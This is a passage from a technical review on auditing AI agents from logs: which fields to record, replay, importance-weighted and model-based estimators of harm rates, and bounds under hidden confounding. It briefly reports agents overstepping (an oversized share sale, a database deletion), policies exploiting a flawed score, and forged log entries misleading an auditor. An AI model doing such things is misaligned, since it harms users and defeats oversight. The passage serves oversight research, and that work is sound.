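Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of omitting the timing of each harm from a log of 300 episodes. With the timing, at most 12 episodes still counted as harmful under the stopping rule, and the auditor could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate was no higher than 6.4%. Without it, 37 episodes counted as harmful, and the certified upper limit rose to 15.9%. A company that allows a harm rate of up to 10% would approve the rule only if the log included the timing, even though the runs are the same. A larger log would not remove the ambiguity, because every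 record would still lack the timing.

They also prove more generally that a log is sufficient for evaluating the agreeing and stopped episodes if and only if episodes with identical log records contribute equally to the answer. No single list of fields therefore suits every system. In the airline setting, the bookings depended only on the agent's recorded calls, so the researchers could rerun the harm checker and recover the timing in all 1,200 episodes.

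The same problem arises when a company gives an outside auditor a trimmed dataset. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for cases with a single decision, the released data determine the target policy's average result if and only if, for each action, all the situations merged into one record have the same importance weight.

For example, suppose a data release doesn't record whether each system was a production system or a test system, and the two are equally common. The old policy deletes files half the time on both. The target policy deletes files 10% of the time on production systems and 90% of the time on test systems. The released data show that one deletion in ten causes harm, and that no harm occurs without a deletion. If all the harm was on production systems, the target policy's harm rate is 1%. If it was all on test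 systems, the rate is 9%. Both possibilities produce the same released data, however many records there are, so telling them apart requires a field that identifies the type of system.

Even a detailed log may lack the particular details that replay needs. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts to exercise, and a rule that depends on whether someone took fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. When they grouped the step counts into five-minute blocks, between 6.4% and 6.9% of 6,590 time points became impossible to classify, and with half-hour blocks at least a third did. With just the 40-minute total, they could classify every point. They also show that released data can determine the difference between two policies' results even when it can't determine either result on its own. An auditor who needs only the average difference in harm may therefore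 manage with less data, which is useful when privacy rules limit what a company can share.

Some harms can be detected only if the log records the circumstances of an action. For example, sending a marketing draft to an outside platform is routine unless an earlier step copied internal prices into it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but it breaks policy in only one of them. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A checker that reconstructed approvals, data sensitivity and similar facts from the earlier steps and the surrounding records caught 96%. The researchers chose cases in which the final action alone doesn't reveal the violation, so 9% is not a typical detection rate. In their audit of a working e-commerce agent, the gap between the two checkers was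 smaller but still large, at 49 points instead of 87.

### Records that can be run again

Rerunning an episode often requires more than a readable transcript. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. A developer can then change one component, run it live, and use the recorded outputs for the others. In one of its six test incidents, an agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. When the incident is replayed with a cap on trade size, the cap blocks the sale.

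If the replay had supplied the recorded output of every component, including the trading tool, the sale would have gone through again with or without the cap. In all six incidents, such a test failed both the repaired and the faulty code. The incidents are tiny and use simulated models, so they show how the method works more than how well it would do on a real failure.

Using recorded outputs also avoids the problem that a model can respond differently to the same request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that returns the stored response whenever a replayed request matches a logged one. This works up to the first deviation, after which the agent may make a request that has no recorded response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) requires the experiment to have an explicit rule for such requests. Replay can fail earlier if a component has hidden inputs. For example, a tool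 that reads the clock or a live database can give a different answer to the same recorded request. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore requires the log to capture every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state of the run.

Existing logs may rarely meet that standard. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored a small set of public and bundled agent traces, and none met the conditions for rerunning a decision under altered permissions or oversight. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

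*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for working out which agent in a group was responsible for an accident, shows the value of being able to rerun an episode. It removes a suspected cause, runs the episode again, and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls. On groups of language models solving math problems, its error in assigning responsibility was between 0.159 and 0.170, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Du and Chen then tried 184 logs from an existing benchmark that could not be rerun. Limited to reading, Audita lost its advantage, naming the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges.

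The two comparisons use different measures, and in the first one the correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, which accounts for part of its lead. But the result on static logs is hard to dismiss, because the people who reported it had good reason to hope for a better one. That result also matters for incidents like the deletion of SaaStr's database, where outsiders have only public reports.

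Du and Chen also tested the effect of tampering with the log, which is a concern when the company under audit keeps it. In an unsigned copy, forged entries led their system to blame an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The forgeries had no effect when entries were signed and sealed. Deletions still removed information, but they left a visible gap.

### A checklist of log fields

An auditor who can influence what a company records should ask for the fields below before the agent is deployed. The list omits the old rule's decisions because the auditor can recompute them from the rule's inputs.

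| Field | Purpose | Can be left out if |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposed command in full, and anything else the approval rule reads | Finding the first deviation | A fixed program can recompute it |
| The step at which each harm occurred | Telling whether a stop would have come in time | A fixed checker can recover it from the logged calls |
| Cost at each step | Valuing a stopped run | The audit concerns harm alone |
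| Every model response and tool result | Replaying without calling the model or tools again | The change affects only a rule that reads other logged fields |
| Model input, model version, sampling settings, random seed and server settings | Running the agent again | No rerun of the agent is planned |
| Approvals, permissions, data sensitivity and destinations | Recognizing harm that depends on context | The definition of harm ignores context |
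| User messages, clock readings and the order of events | Rebuilding the state before the deviation | Saved states already contain them |
| Saved state before each command that a stricter rule might refuse | Rerunning continuing episodes | Every rule under review ends the run |
| Probability of each action under the old policy | Calculating importance weights | The auditor can recompute it or will not use weights |
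| Dated changes to models, tools and instructions | Checking that nothing else changed | Never |
| Jobs that the old policy rejected or sent elsewhere | Knowing which work the log lacks | The agent received every job |
| Signatures and seals on entries | Detecting forged or deleted records | The auditor made and kept the log |

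## Estimating the average harm rate of the target policy

Replay can use a logged episode only until the target policy makes a different decision, which happens almost immediately with a new model. Importance weighting can use any logged episode that the target policy *could* have produced.

The estimators below all aim at the average harm rate, $J(\text{target})$, and all need coverage, no hidden confounders and an unchanged world.

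### Weighting whole episodes

Suppose an agent decides once per episode whether to back up a file before editing it. The logging policy makes a backup half the time, and the target policy would make one 90% of the time. In a log of 1,000 episodes, 500 have a backup and 10 of those end in harm. The other 500 have no backup and 100 of those end in harm, so the logged harm rate is 11%. An episode with a backup gets the weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one without gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted harms add up to 10 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 38, so the target policy's estimated harm rate is 38/1,000 = 3.8%.

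With several decisions per episode, the auditor multiplies the ratios. Write $c_t$ for everything the agent has seen by step $t$, and $\pi_L$ and $\pi_T$ for the action probabilities under the logging and target policies. The weight of episode $i$, and the *ordinary importance sampling* estimate from $n$ episodes, are

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_T(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_L(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})},\qquad \hat J_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i h_i.$$

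If the probabilities are right, this estimate is right on average and the weights should average about 1. An average weight far from 1, or an estimated harm rate above 100%, means that a few episodes dominate the estimate or that the probabilities are wrong.

*Weighted importance sampling*, also called self-normalized, divides by the total weight instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

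The result always lies between 0 and 100%, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. It can also look plausible when it is unreliable. If one episode carries nearly all the weight, for example, the estimate is essentially that episode's outcome.

To catch this, the auditor calculates the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry about as much information as the weighted log:

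$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single episode has all the weight. In the backup example it is 610, about two-fifths less than the number of episodes in the log.

*Per-decision importance sampling* drops ratios that can't matter. Harm at step 5 doesn't depend on what the agent does at step 6, so the auditor needs only the ratios up to step 5. Treat an episode as finished at its first harm, and let $h_{i,t}$ be 1 if that harm occurs at step $t$. Then

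$$\hat J_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,h_{i,t},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi_T(a_{i,k}\mid c_{i,k})}{\pi_L(a_{i,k}\mid c_{i,k})}.$$

This works only if the log records when each harm occurred, and it still produces extreme values when the products grow large. Dividing by the total weight at each step makes the values less extreme but can introduce another error, which *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes for a word game. Games end at different times, so the totals at later steps include only the games still being played. Keeping each finished game in the total, with its last weight and a score of zero, corrects the error.

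### Long episodes and rare harms

Suppose the target policy makes one fixed choice at each step, and the logging policy makes the same choice 95% of the time. An episode gets a nonzero weight only if it matches the target policy at every step. Over 20 steps, $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of episodes match. Over 100 steps, only about 0.6% match, which is about 59 episodes in a log of 10,000. Each of those has the same weight, about 169, so the effective sample size is also about 59.

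If none of the 59 matching episodes contains harm, the estimate is zero. The 95% upper limit is the harm rate $r$ at which there would be a 5% chance that all 59 are harmless. Solving $(1-r)^{59}=0.05$ gives $r\approx5\%$. To show a harm rate below 1%, the auditor would need 299 matching episodes without harm, which would require a log of about 50,000 episodes. To show a rate below 0.1%, the auditor would need a log of about 500,000.

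Rare harms are the hardest to estimate because each harmful episode changes the estimate so much. If the target policy's true harm rate is 0.1%, the log's 59 episodes can't produce an estimate close to it. There is a 94% chance that they contain no harm, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1.7%, which is 17 times too high.

Per-decision weighting helps if harm comes early. About 77% of the episodes match the target policy for the first five steps, so the log has plenty of evidence about harm at step 5. For harm at step 100, the auditor still has only the 59 episodes that match for all 100 steps.

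A high effective sample size can also be misleading. Suppose the target policy runs a dangerous command in 2% of episodes, the logging policy runs it in one episode in 10,000, and the two policies otherwise behave alike. A log of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such command. All the weights are then equal, the effective sample size is 10,000, and the estimate leaves out the danger. A log with one such episode is more informative, but that episode has a weight of 200, which lowers the effective sample size to about 2,000. An auditor should therefore also sample the target policy's choices in logged situations and list any choices that don't appear in the log.

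### Weighting situations instead of episodes

Every past choice stays in the product of ratios, even one that no longer matters. If an agent opened the wrong file at step 3 and closed it at step 4, harm at step 90 probably has nothing to do with it. *Marginal importance sampling*, which Li and colleagues use in their audits, weights each step by how often the two policies reach that situation and take that action. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Without the discounting of later steps that Li and colleagues apply, the estimate is

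$$\hat J_{\text{marginal}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t\frac{d_T(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}{d_L(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}\,h_{i,t}.$$

If the situation at the start of each step in the 95% example doesn't depend on earlier steps, a matching step has a weight close to 1/0.95. The auditor can then use 95% of the steps instead of 0.6% of the episodes.

The method has two weaknesses. The auditor doesn't know $d_T$ and has to estimate it from the log, and $s$ must contain everything in the past that affects later events. A language-model agent reads its whole transcript, so strictly speaking, it never meets the same situation twice. If $s$ is the full transcript, the ratio of visits turns back into the old product, and the method has no advantage. The auditor therefore has to summarize the transcript, for example by recording which permissions the agent holds and whether it is connected to a production system.

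If the summary leaves out something that matters, such as a password the agent copied ten steps earlier, the estimate will be wrong even though the weights look normal. One check is to add detail to the summary and see whether the estimate changes.

### Predicting harm with a model

*Model-based estimation* avoids weights by fitting a model of the environment to the log. The model predicts what a tool will return after any action and whether harm will follow. The auditor then runs the target policy inside the model and counts the harms. The model must be accurate for the actions the target policy takes, which may be the ones that appear least often in the log. Errors also build up over an episode. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, only 37% of its 100-step episodes contain no error. These errors are hard to detect because simulated episodes can look plausible, and thousands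 of them will agree closely when they share the same faulty model.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids simulating whole episodes. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the probability of harm at this step or later if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the target policy from then on. This probability satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=E\Big[h+(1-h)\sum_{a'}\pi_T(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $h$ is 1 if harm occurs at this step and $s'$ is the next situation. The auditor starts with $Q=0$ everywhere, calculates the quantity in brackets for every logged step, and fits a regression that predicts it from $s$ and $a$. The fitted values become the new $Q$, and the auditor repeats the process until they settle. Each round carries information about harm one step further back. The final estimate is the average of $V(s)=\sum_a\pi_T(a\mid s)Q(s,a)$ over the situations in which episodes start.

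This method needs the same complete summary of each situation as before, and a regression that is accurate for the target policy's actions. Signs of trouble are probabilities outside 0 to 1, values that never converge, and answers that change with the type of regression. When the log has few examples of an action, the regression extrapolates, and the next round uses the extrapolated values as data.

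A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted episodes to correct it:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[V(s_{i,1})+\sum_t\rho_{i,t}\big(h_{i,t}+V(s_{i,t+1})-Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big],$$

with $V=0$ once an episode has ended. In the backup example, suppose a model correctly predicts 20% harm without a backup but predicts 5% with one, when the log shows 2%. Its estimate for the target policy is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Among the 500 episodes with a backup, the model expected 25 harms and the log has 10. The difference of −15, multiplied by the weight of 1.8 and divided by 1,000, lowers the estimate by 2.7 points, to the correct 3.8%.

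The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the model is right. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) prove this for single responses from a language model in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. But the protection is weak when few episodes have usable weights. *OTROPE* shows in a simulated test that nearly all the weights can be close to zero, so the correction vanishes and the model's error remains. In other cases, one enormous weight makes the correction absurd. An auditor should report how large the correction is and how many episodes it comes from.

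### When the actions are text

A single action by a language model can be a message of a thousand tokens (word fragments), and its probability is the product of the token probabilities. If the target model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the logging model did, the message's weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

People who train language models on text generated by older versions of the model have the same problem. One remedy is to weight each message by its average ratio per token, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias that depends on length. If every token had a ratio of 1.01, a ten-token message and a thousand-token message would both get a weight of 1.01, when the correct weights are about 1.10 and 21,000.

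#### What logged token probabilities can mend

Many logs contain only the text, so the auditor must feed it back into the logging model to compute how probable it was. This can be unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on responses to 4,961 user prompts. One of their target policies was a clone of the logging policy, with the same model and instructions but a different random seed. All its weights should have been 1, which would make the effective sample size 100% of the log, but it was only 26%. They suspect mismatches in how the software split text into tokens, and variation in the provider's output. A company that saves each token's probability when the model generates it would avoid that error for the logging policy, though the target model would still have to score the logged text.

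Saved probabilities can't make up for responses missing from the log. For the other three policies, which used a larger model or different instructions, the effective sample size was below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan raised it to between 82% and 95% by smoothing the weights, but the smoothed estimates ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Between 19% and 49% of the logged responses fell in the range typical of the target policy, and smoothing made the weights more equal without adding responses in that range.

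The Wordle experiment separates the two problems, because its small language model chose from a closed list of 156 words and the probabilities were exact. The log contained 2,000 games, and in 15% of turns the program tried a different word, so every word had some chance of appearing. For a policy that played much like the logged one, the effective sample size was 64% of the log, and the policy's estimated score of 0.397 fell between the results of two live tests, 0.385 and 0.401. For a policy that had learned to play better, the effective sample size was only 3%. For three policies that had learned to exploit a flawed score, it rounded to zero. The games lasted about five turns, so neither long episodes nor bad probabilities explain these low values. A low effective sample size shows that a policy has changed a lot, whether for better or worse.

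Token probabilities can also describe the wrong action. In a simulated household example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1," but the agent was already there, so the command wasn't available. The software that matched text to allowed commands sent the agent to a cabinet instead. The correct weight for the cabinet command would use the combined probability of every text that leads to it, and nobody can list all of those texts. Another problem is that at temperature 0 the log covers only the model's top choice, even though the token probabilities seem to show that alternatives were possible.

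#### Coarser actions and fresh responses

Grouping actions that have the same effect makes the weights less extreme. Bhargava and colleagues studied logs in which people ranked a model's responses, and assumed that preferences depended on which responses people saw, not on the order in which they appeared. Seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders, but when the auditor ignores the order and the log shows all seven every time, every weight is 1. For an agent, the auditor might group messages by the command they lead to. The grouping is safe only if the differences it ignores affect neither the harm nor what the agent does next.

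If the target model can be run safely, generating new responses and predicting their quality often works better. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap language model score new responses, then calibrated those scores against a small number of grades from a stronger model, GPT-5. This method ordered 94% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 38% for weighted importance sampling. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimate did not improve the results.

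Landesberg and Narayan found that the cheap judge overrated a policy they had designed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge calibrated on a well-behaved policy may therefore fail to detect harm from a badly behaved one. They recommend checking the calibration with 50 to 200 reliable grades for each new policy.

*OTROPE* also uses fresh responses, along with an older model's responses that people have labeled. A judge scores both sets. The method then corrects the judge's errors using the labeled responses, giving the most weight to those closest in meaning to the new ones. It needs no probabilities, but its measure of similarity has to capture whatever makes a response harmful. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts may count as similar when they differ only by a negation. For example, "Delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" could count as similar.

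These methods suit single replies, but an agent's second action depends on the result of its first, which the auditor can get only by running or simulating the command.

### Learning a simulator from agent logs

Liu and colleagues built such a simulator, called ADWM. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as a short list of numbers. It predicts the next observation by starting from random numbers and refining them in 50 steps to fit the history and the agent's latest action. The target agent then chooses its next action, and the simulator and agent alternate until the simulated episode ends. A separate part of the model predicts the score.

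The tests covered question answering (HotpotQA), science tasks (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The log for each test held 256 to 744 episodes, which averaged 6 to 30 steps. The target agents were published models that hadn't contributed to the log. To get policies of varying quality, Liu and colleagues replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each agent's actions with random ones. They then ran every version live for 64 to 128 episodes and compared the order of the live scores with the order of the estimates using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

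| Test | Rank correlation | Agent's live score | ADWM's estimate | Live score with random actions | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

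ADWM's estimates rank the policies mostly correctly, but their values are far off. For the unaltered agents, the estimates are three to seven times the live scores. When all actions are random, the two ALFWorld agents are the same policy, which never succeeded in live runs, yet ADWM's estimates for it were 0.541 and 0.778. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues showed the simulator each successful episode five times during training, because successes were rare. They acknowledge that rank correlation doesn't test absolute values. An auditor who has to decide whether a harm rate is below 2% can't use estimates with errors this large.

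Even the ranking results are fragile. Each correlation in the table is based on five versions of one agent. The versions differ only in how often they act at random, which should be easier to detect than a subtle change in behavior. For the second ALFWorld agent, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds, and the table shows the correlation computed from the averaged estimates. In a sixth comparison, with ten versions of two HotpotQA agents, the correlation was 0.81.

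The older estimators did worse on average than ADWM, which had a mean rank correlation of 0.82 over the six comparisons. The means were 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation, −0.15 for doubly robust estimation and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling. The episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate of a score that can't exceed 1 was about $6\times10^{20}$. However, these methods had little chance of doing well, because the logging models ran at temperature 0 and the probabilities were approximations that ignored how the software rewrites commands.

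Two of the estimators that failed still produced high correlations. Weighted importance sampling reached 0.90 or more in three of the comparisons, but Liu and colleagues traced this to ties between numbers too small for the computer to tell apart. Fitted Q-evaluation at first scored about 0.9 in every comparison, because the standard formula lowers the estimate as the share of random actions rises, regardless of the agent. When Liu and colleagues corrected this, most of the correlation disappeared. A high correlation over five versions can come from an estimator that has learned nothing about the agent, so ADWM's figures should be read with the same caution.

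Liu and colleagues also could not identify a good simulator by testing its predictions on held-out logged episodes. They found no consistent relation between prediction error and the accuracy of the final estimates.

### Evaluating a few choices: the health coach

Importance weights are much easier to manage when the policies differ in only a few recorded choices. In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a language-model coach that discusses users' fitness-device data. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its 350 turns. The researchers reduced each turn to two choices, which tool to use (if any) and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and weighted the eight possible actions rather than the text. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

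They compared a policy that always uses a tool with one that never does. The always-tool policy had the higher average on a total score that combined user satisfaction, tool success and engagement, at 0.304 compared with 0.044. But among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower with the always-tool policy than with the no-tool policy, and the score for tool success and engagement was 0.315 lower. Users with high literacy and low confidence did better on both measures with the always-tool policy. A company that looked only at the average would have chosen the always-tool policy, even though it seemed to serve one group badly.

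The average depended on how Ozolcer and Bae combined the scores. Their total weighted satisfaction twice as heavily for users with low literacy as for other users. On the unweighted score for tool success and engagement, the always-tool policy came last of the four policies they tested. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing both results could have recommended either policy.

With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one user, so a difference between groups may reflect only one person's taste. The 95% intervals for the two averages also overlap. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately, using the logged conversation up to that point. Their estimates therefore leave out how a coach that always uses tools would change the rest of the conversation, for example by making a user quit. The result is a good reason to test the policy separately on users with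 low literacy and high confidence before approving it, but it doesn't establish that the policy would harm them.

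## Allowing for causes the log does not record

The estimators of average harm all assume that the log records everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Suppose the users of a coding agent needed 1,000 database changes. They let the agent apply 700 and made the other 300 by hand. Of the agent's 700 changes, 35 (5%) caused harm. The company wants to know what the harm rate would have been if the agent had applied all 1,000.

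The users knew that 200 of the changes affected tables that other teams' programs relied on, but the log does not record this. They let the agent apply only 50 of these risky changes, and 22 of the 50 caused harm. The agent also applied 650 of the 800 routine changes, and 13 of those caused harm. At the same rates, applying all 1,000 changes would cause harm in 88 risky cases and 16 routine ones, so the true harm rate if every change were applied is 10.4%.

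No estimator can find this from the log. Importance weighting gives each of the agent's changes a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43, which gives an estimate of 35 × 1.43/1,000 = 5%. A model fitted to the log also predicts 5%, and the doubly robust correction is zero because the model matches the logged cases. The effective sample size is high, at 700, and a million more records would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The correct weight for a risky change is 200/50 = 4, but an auditor can't calculate it without the missing field.

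### When an agent's log has this problem

Hospital records almost always omit some confounders. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) notes that doctors act on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, little of which is recorded.

A language-model agent chooses its actions based on its input and random draws. If the log records the full input, anything outside the log can have influenced the choice only through that input. A failing disk may cause harm, but it confounds the estimate only if the choice of action also depended on it in a way the log does not record. Estimates of averages from such a log therefore need no allowance for hidden confounders, although estimates for single episodes still depend on the noise model.

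Unrecorded causes become a problem again when people or other software share in the decision. A user who rejects a command may know that the server is fragile, even if the log doesn't show it. If the same reviewers will oversee the target policy, the auditor can avoid this problem by treating the agent's *proposal* as the action and the reviewer's response as part of the environment, because the agent made the proposal from logged input alone. This works only if the log includes rejected proposals, and it doesn't help a company that wants to remove the reviewers.

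Routing can also bias comparisons between models. If a dispatcher sends hard jobs to the stronger of two models, that model may have the worse record. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems at technology firms use features that nobody logs.

Unrecorded causes can also influence which model a user chooses. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a difficult code repository, which can affect both which coding assistant a developer picks and whether its patch works. They propose combining a small experiment that assigns models at random with a replay of each model on stored inputs. The experiment measures how people score a given output, and the replay shows which outputs each model would produce. They prove that these two sources are enough to compare the models, and they use the confounded log only to reduce random error.

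In the summarization test, adding the log helped when the experiment had 20 scored outputs, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better. The test used artificial logs drawn from stored summaries, so real logs may stop helping at a different sample size. The proof also covers only single replies. In a longer exchange, what the user knows affects their next message and, through it, the model's later output.

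Dropping a field from a complete log can create a confounder. If the logging policy used the field, the auditor needs it to calculate the weights, even if the target policy won't see it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies the case where the log contains information that is unavailable once the new policy runs.

### The worst case

Without the missing field, an auditor can still calculate how bad the answer could be. In the database example, 3.5% of all changes were applied by the agent and caused harm. The log shows nothing about what the agent would have done to the other 30%. If it would have harmed none of them, the harm rate for applying everything is 3.5%. If it would have harmed all of them, the rate is 33.5%. Writing $A=a$ for cases in which the log shows action $a$, and $Y_a$ for the outcome under that action, the general form is

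$$P(A=a,\,Y=1)\;\le\;P(Y_a=1)\;\le\;P(A=a,\,Y=1)+P(A\neq a).$$

This is the *Manski bound*, named after the economist Charles Manski, who published it in 1990. It holds however strong the hidden confounder is. Its width equals the share of cases in which the logged action differs from the one being evaluated, so a larger log doesn't narrow it. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to sequences of actions and uses it to refute simulators.

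The bound can be enough to approve a change if even 33.5% is tolerable. But it can never show that always taking an action is safer than never taking it. The widths of the two ranges add up to 100 points, so the range for the difference always includes zero.

### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

The worst case assumes that users held back every change that would have gone wrong, which is hard to believe. A *sensitivity model* instead limits how strongly a hidden cause can shift the odds of an action. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses a version in which the auditor picks a factor $\Gamma$ of at least 1. Among cases that look alike in the log, knowing the hidden cause may multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most $\Gamma$.

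Users let the agent act in 70% of cases, which is odds of 7 to 3. With a factor of 2, the odds for any particular change lie between 7 to 6 and 14 to 3, so the probability lies between 54% and 82%. The weight is one divided by that probability. If the log shows the action with probability $p$, the true weight $w$ satisfies

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\;\le\;w\;\le\;1+\Gamma\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

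Each harmful logged case therefore stands for between 1.21 and 1.86 cases, instead of 1.43. Multiplying these bounds by the 3.5% gives a harm rate between 4.25% and 6.5%.

| Factor | Cases that each harmful logged case stands for | Harm rate if the agent applies everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 1.43 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.21 to 1.86 | 4.25% to 6.5% |
| 3 | 1.14 to 2.29 | 4% to 8% |
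| 7 | 1.06 to 4 | 3.7% to 14% |
| No limit | 1 to 9.6 | 3.5% to 33.5% |

An auditor who assumed a factor of 2 would have reported a seemingly cautious range that excludes the true rate of 10.4%. Users let the agent apply a quarter of the risky changes. Those odds, 1 to 3, are a seventh of the overall odds, so the assumed factor was too small.

Papers define the factor differently, so a factor of 3 in one paper is not the same assumption as a factor of 3 in another. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds under two values of the hidden cause, instead of comparing each with the overall odds. The factor here is 13 by their definition, because the odds are 13 to 3 for routine changes and 1 to 3 for risky ones.

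### Many decisions in one episode

Suppose each episode has ten such decisions, the target policy lets the agent act every time, and the weighted estimate of harm is again 5%. With a factor of 2, each decision can multiply the episode's weight from the log by between 0.85 and 1.3. Over ten decisions these limits compound to 0.2 and 13.8, so the range for the harm rate is 1% to 69%. Multiplying the limits overstates the range somewhat, because raising the weights of some episodes means lowering others, but the range still widens as episodes get longer.

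Namkoong and colleagues show how large the error from an unrecorded cause can be, using an example in which the actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss decides the outcome and slightly influences every decision. With a factor of 2 by their definition, the logging policy takes the action 59% of the time after heads and 41% after tails. Over 20 decisions, an episode in which the policy always acts is 1,024 times as likely after heads as after tails. If heads means harm, the estimated harm rate for a policy that always acts is 99.9%, when the true rate is 50%.

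#### One confounded decision

One solution is to assume that the hidden cause affects only one known decision. In a hospital, that might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, after which staff follow standard protocols. The assumption may suit agents better than hospitals, because a user or a router picks the model at the start, often for unrecorded reasons, and the agent then acts on logged input.

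Even for one decision, the obvious bound is too pessimistic because it sets every episode's weight to its worst value at once. Namkoong and colleagues tighten it by also requiring the adjustments to average out to 1, as real probabilities must. In a sepsis simulator with a built-in confounder of factor 5, the tighter bound showed that giving antibiotics early was better up to a factor of 5.6, while the obvious bound could show this only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the limits were 2.78 and 1.32. Both simulations had at most five decisions, and Namkoong and colleagues report that beyond about ten, too few logged episodes resemble the target policy for the estimates to work well.

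#### Causes that don't respond to actions

Kallus and Zhou study processes that run indefinitely, where multiplying the limits would make the range useless. They weight situations instead of whole episodes, and find the lowest and highest values that fit both the log and the factor. Their method requires "memoryless" confounding, meaning that the hidden cause may be a fixed trait of the user or may be drawn afresh at each step, but the agent's past actions must not influence it. They warn that without this condition an auditor may have to be "exponentially conservative".

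A developer's general caution would satisfy the memoryless condition, but starting to check commands by hand after noticing that the agent has damaged a file would violate it, unless the log shows the damage. Kallus and Zhou's method also needs a short list of possible situations, and they tested it only on a random walk and a grid of nine squares. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) derives bounds for several periods without the memoryless condition, but the analyst still has to assume a limit on the confounding in each period.

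#### Causes that last one step

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, do without a factor altogether. They limit how long the hidden cause lasts instead of how strong it is. It may affect one action and the situation that follows, and then it must disappear. Under this assumption, the auditor can apply the Manski bound at each step and work backward from the end. Let $\bar H_t(s)$ be the highest possible probability that an episode in situation $s$ at step $t$ ends in harm. If the logging policy took the target policy's action $a$ in a share $p$ of its visits to $s$, then

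$$\bar H_t(s)=p\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar H_{t+1}(s')+(1-p)\max_{s'}\bar H_{t+1}(s').$$

The log determines the first term. The second assumes that all the unseen cases lead to the worst situation that could follow. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest possible probability. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the resulting range is sharp, meaning that each endpoint is the true probability under some model consistent with the data and the assumptions.

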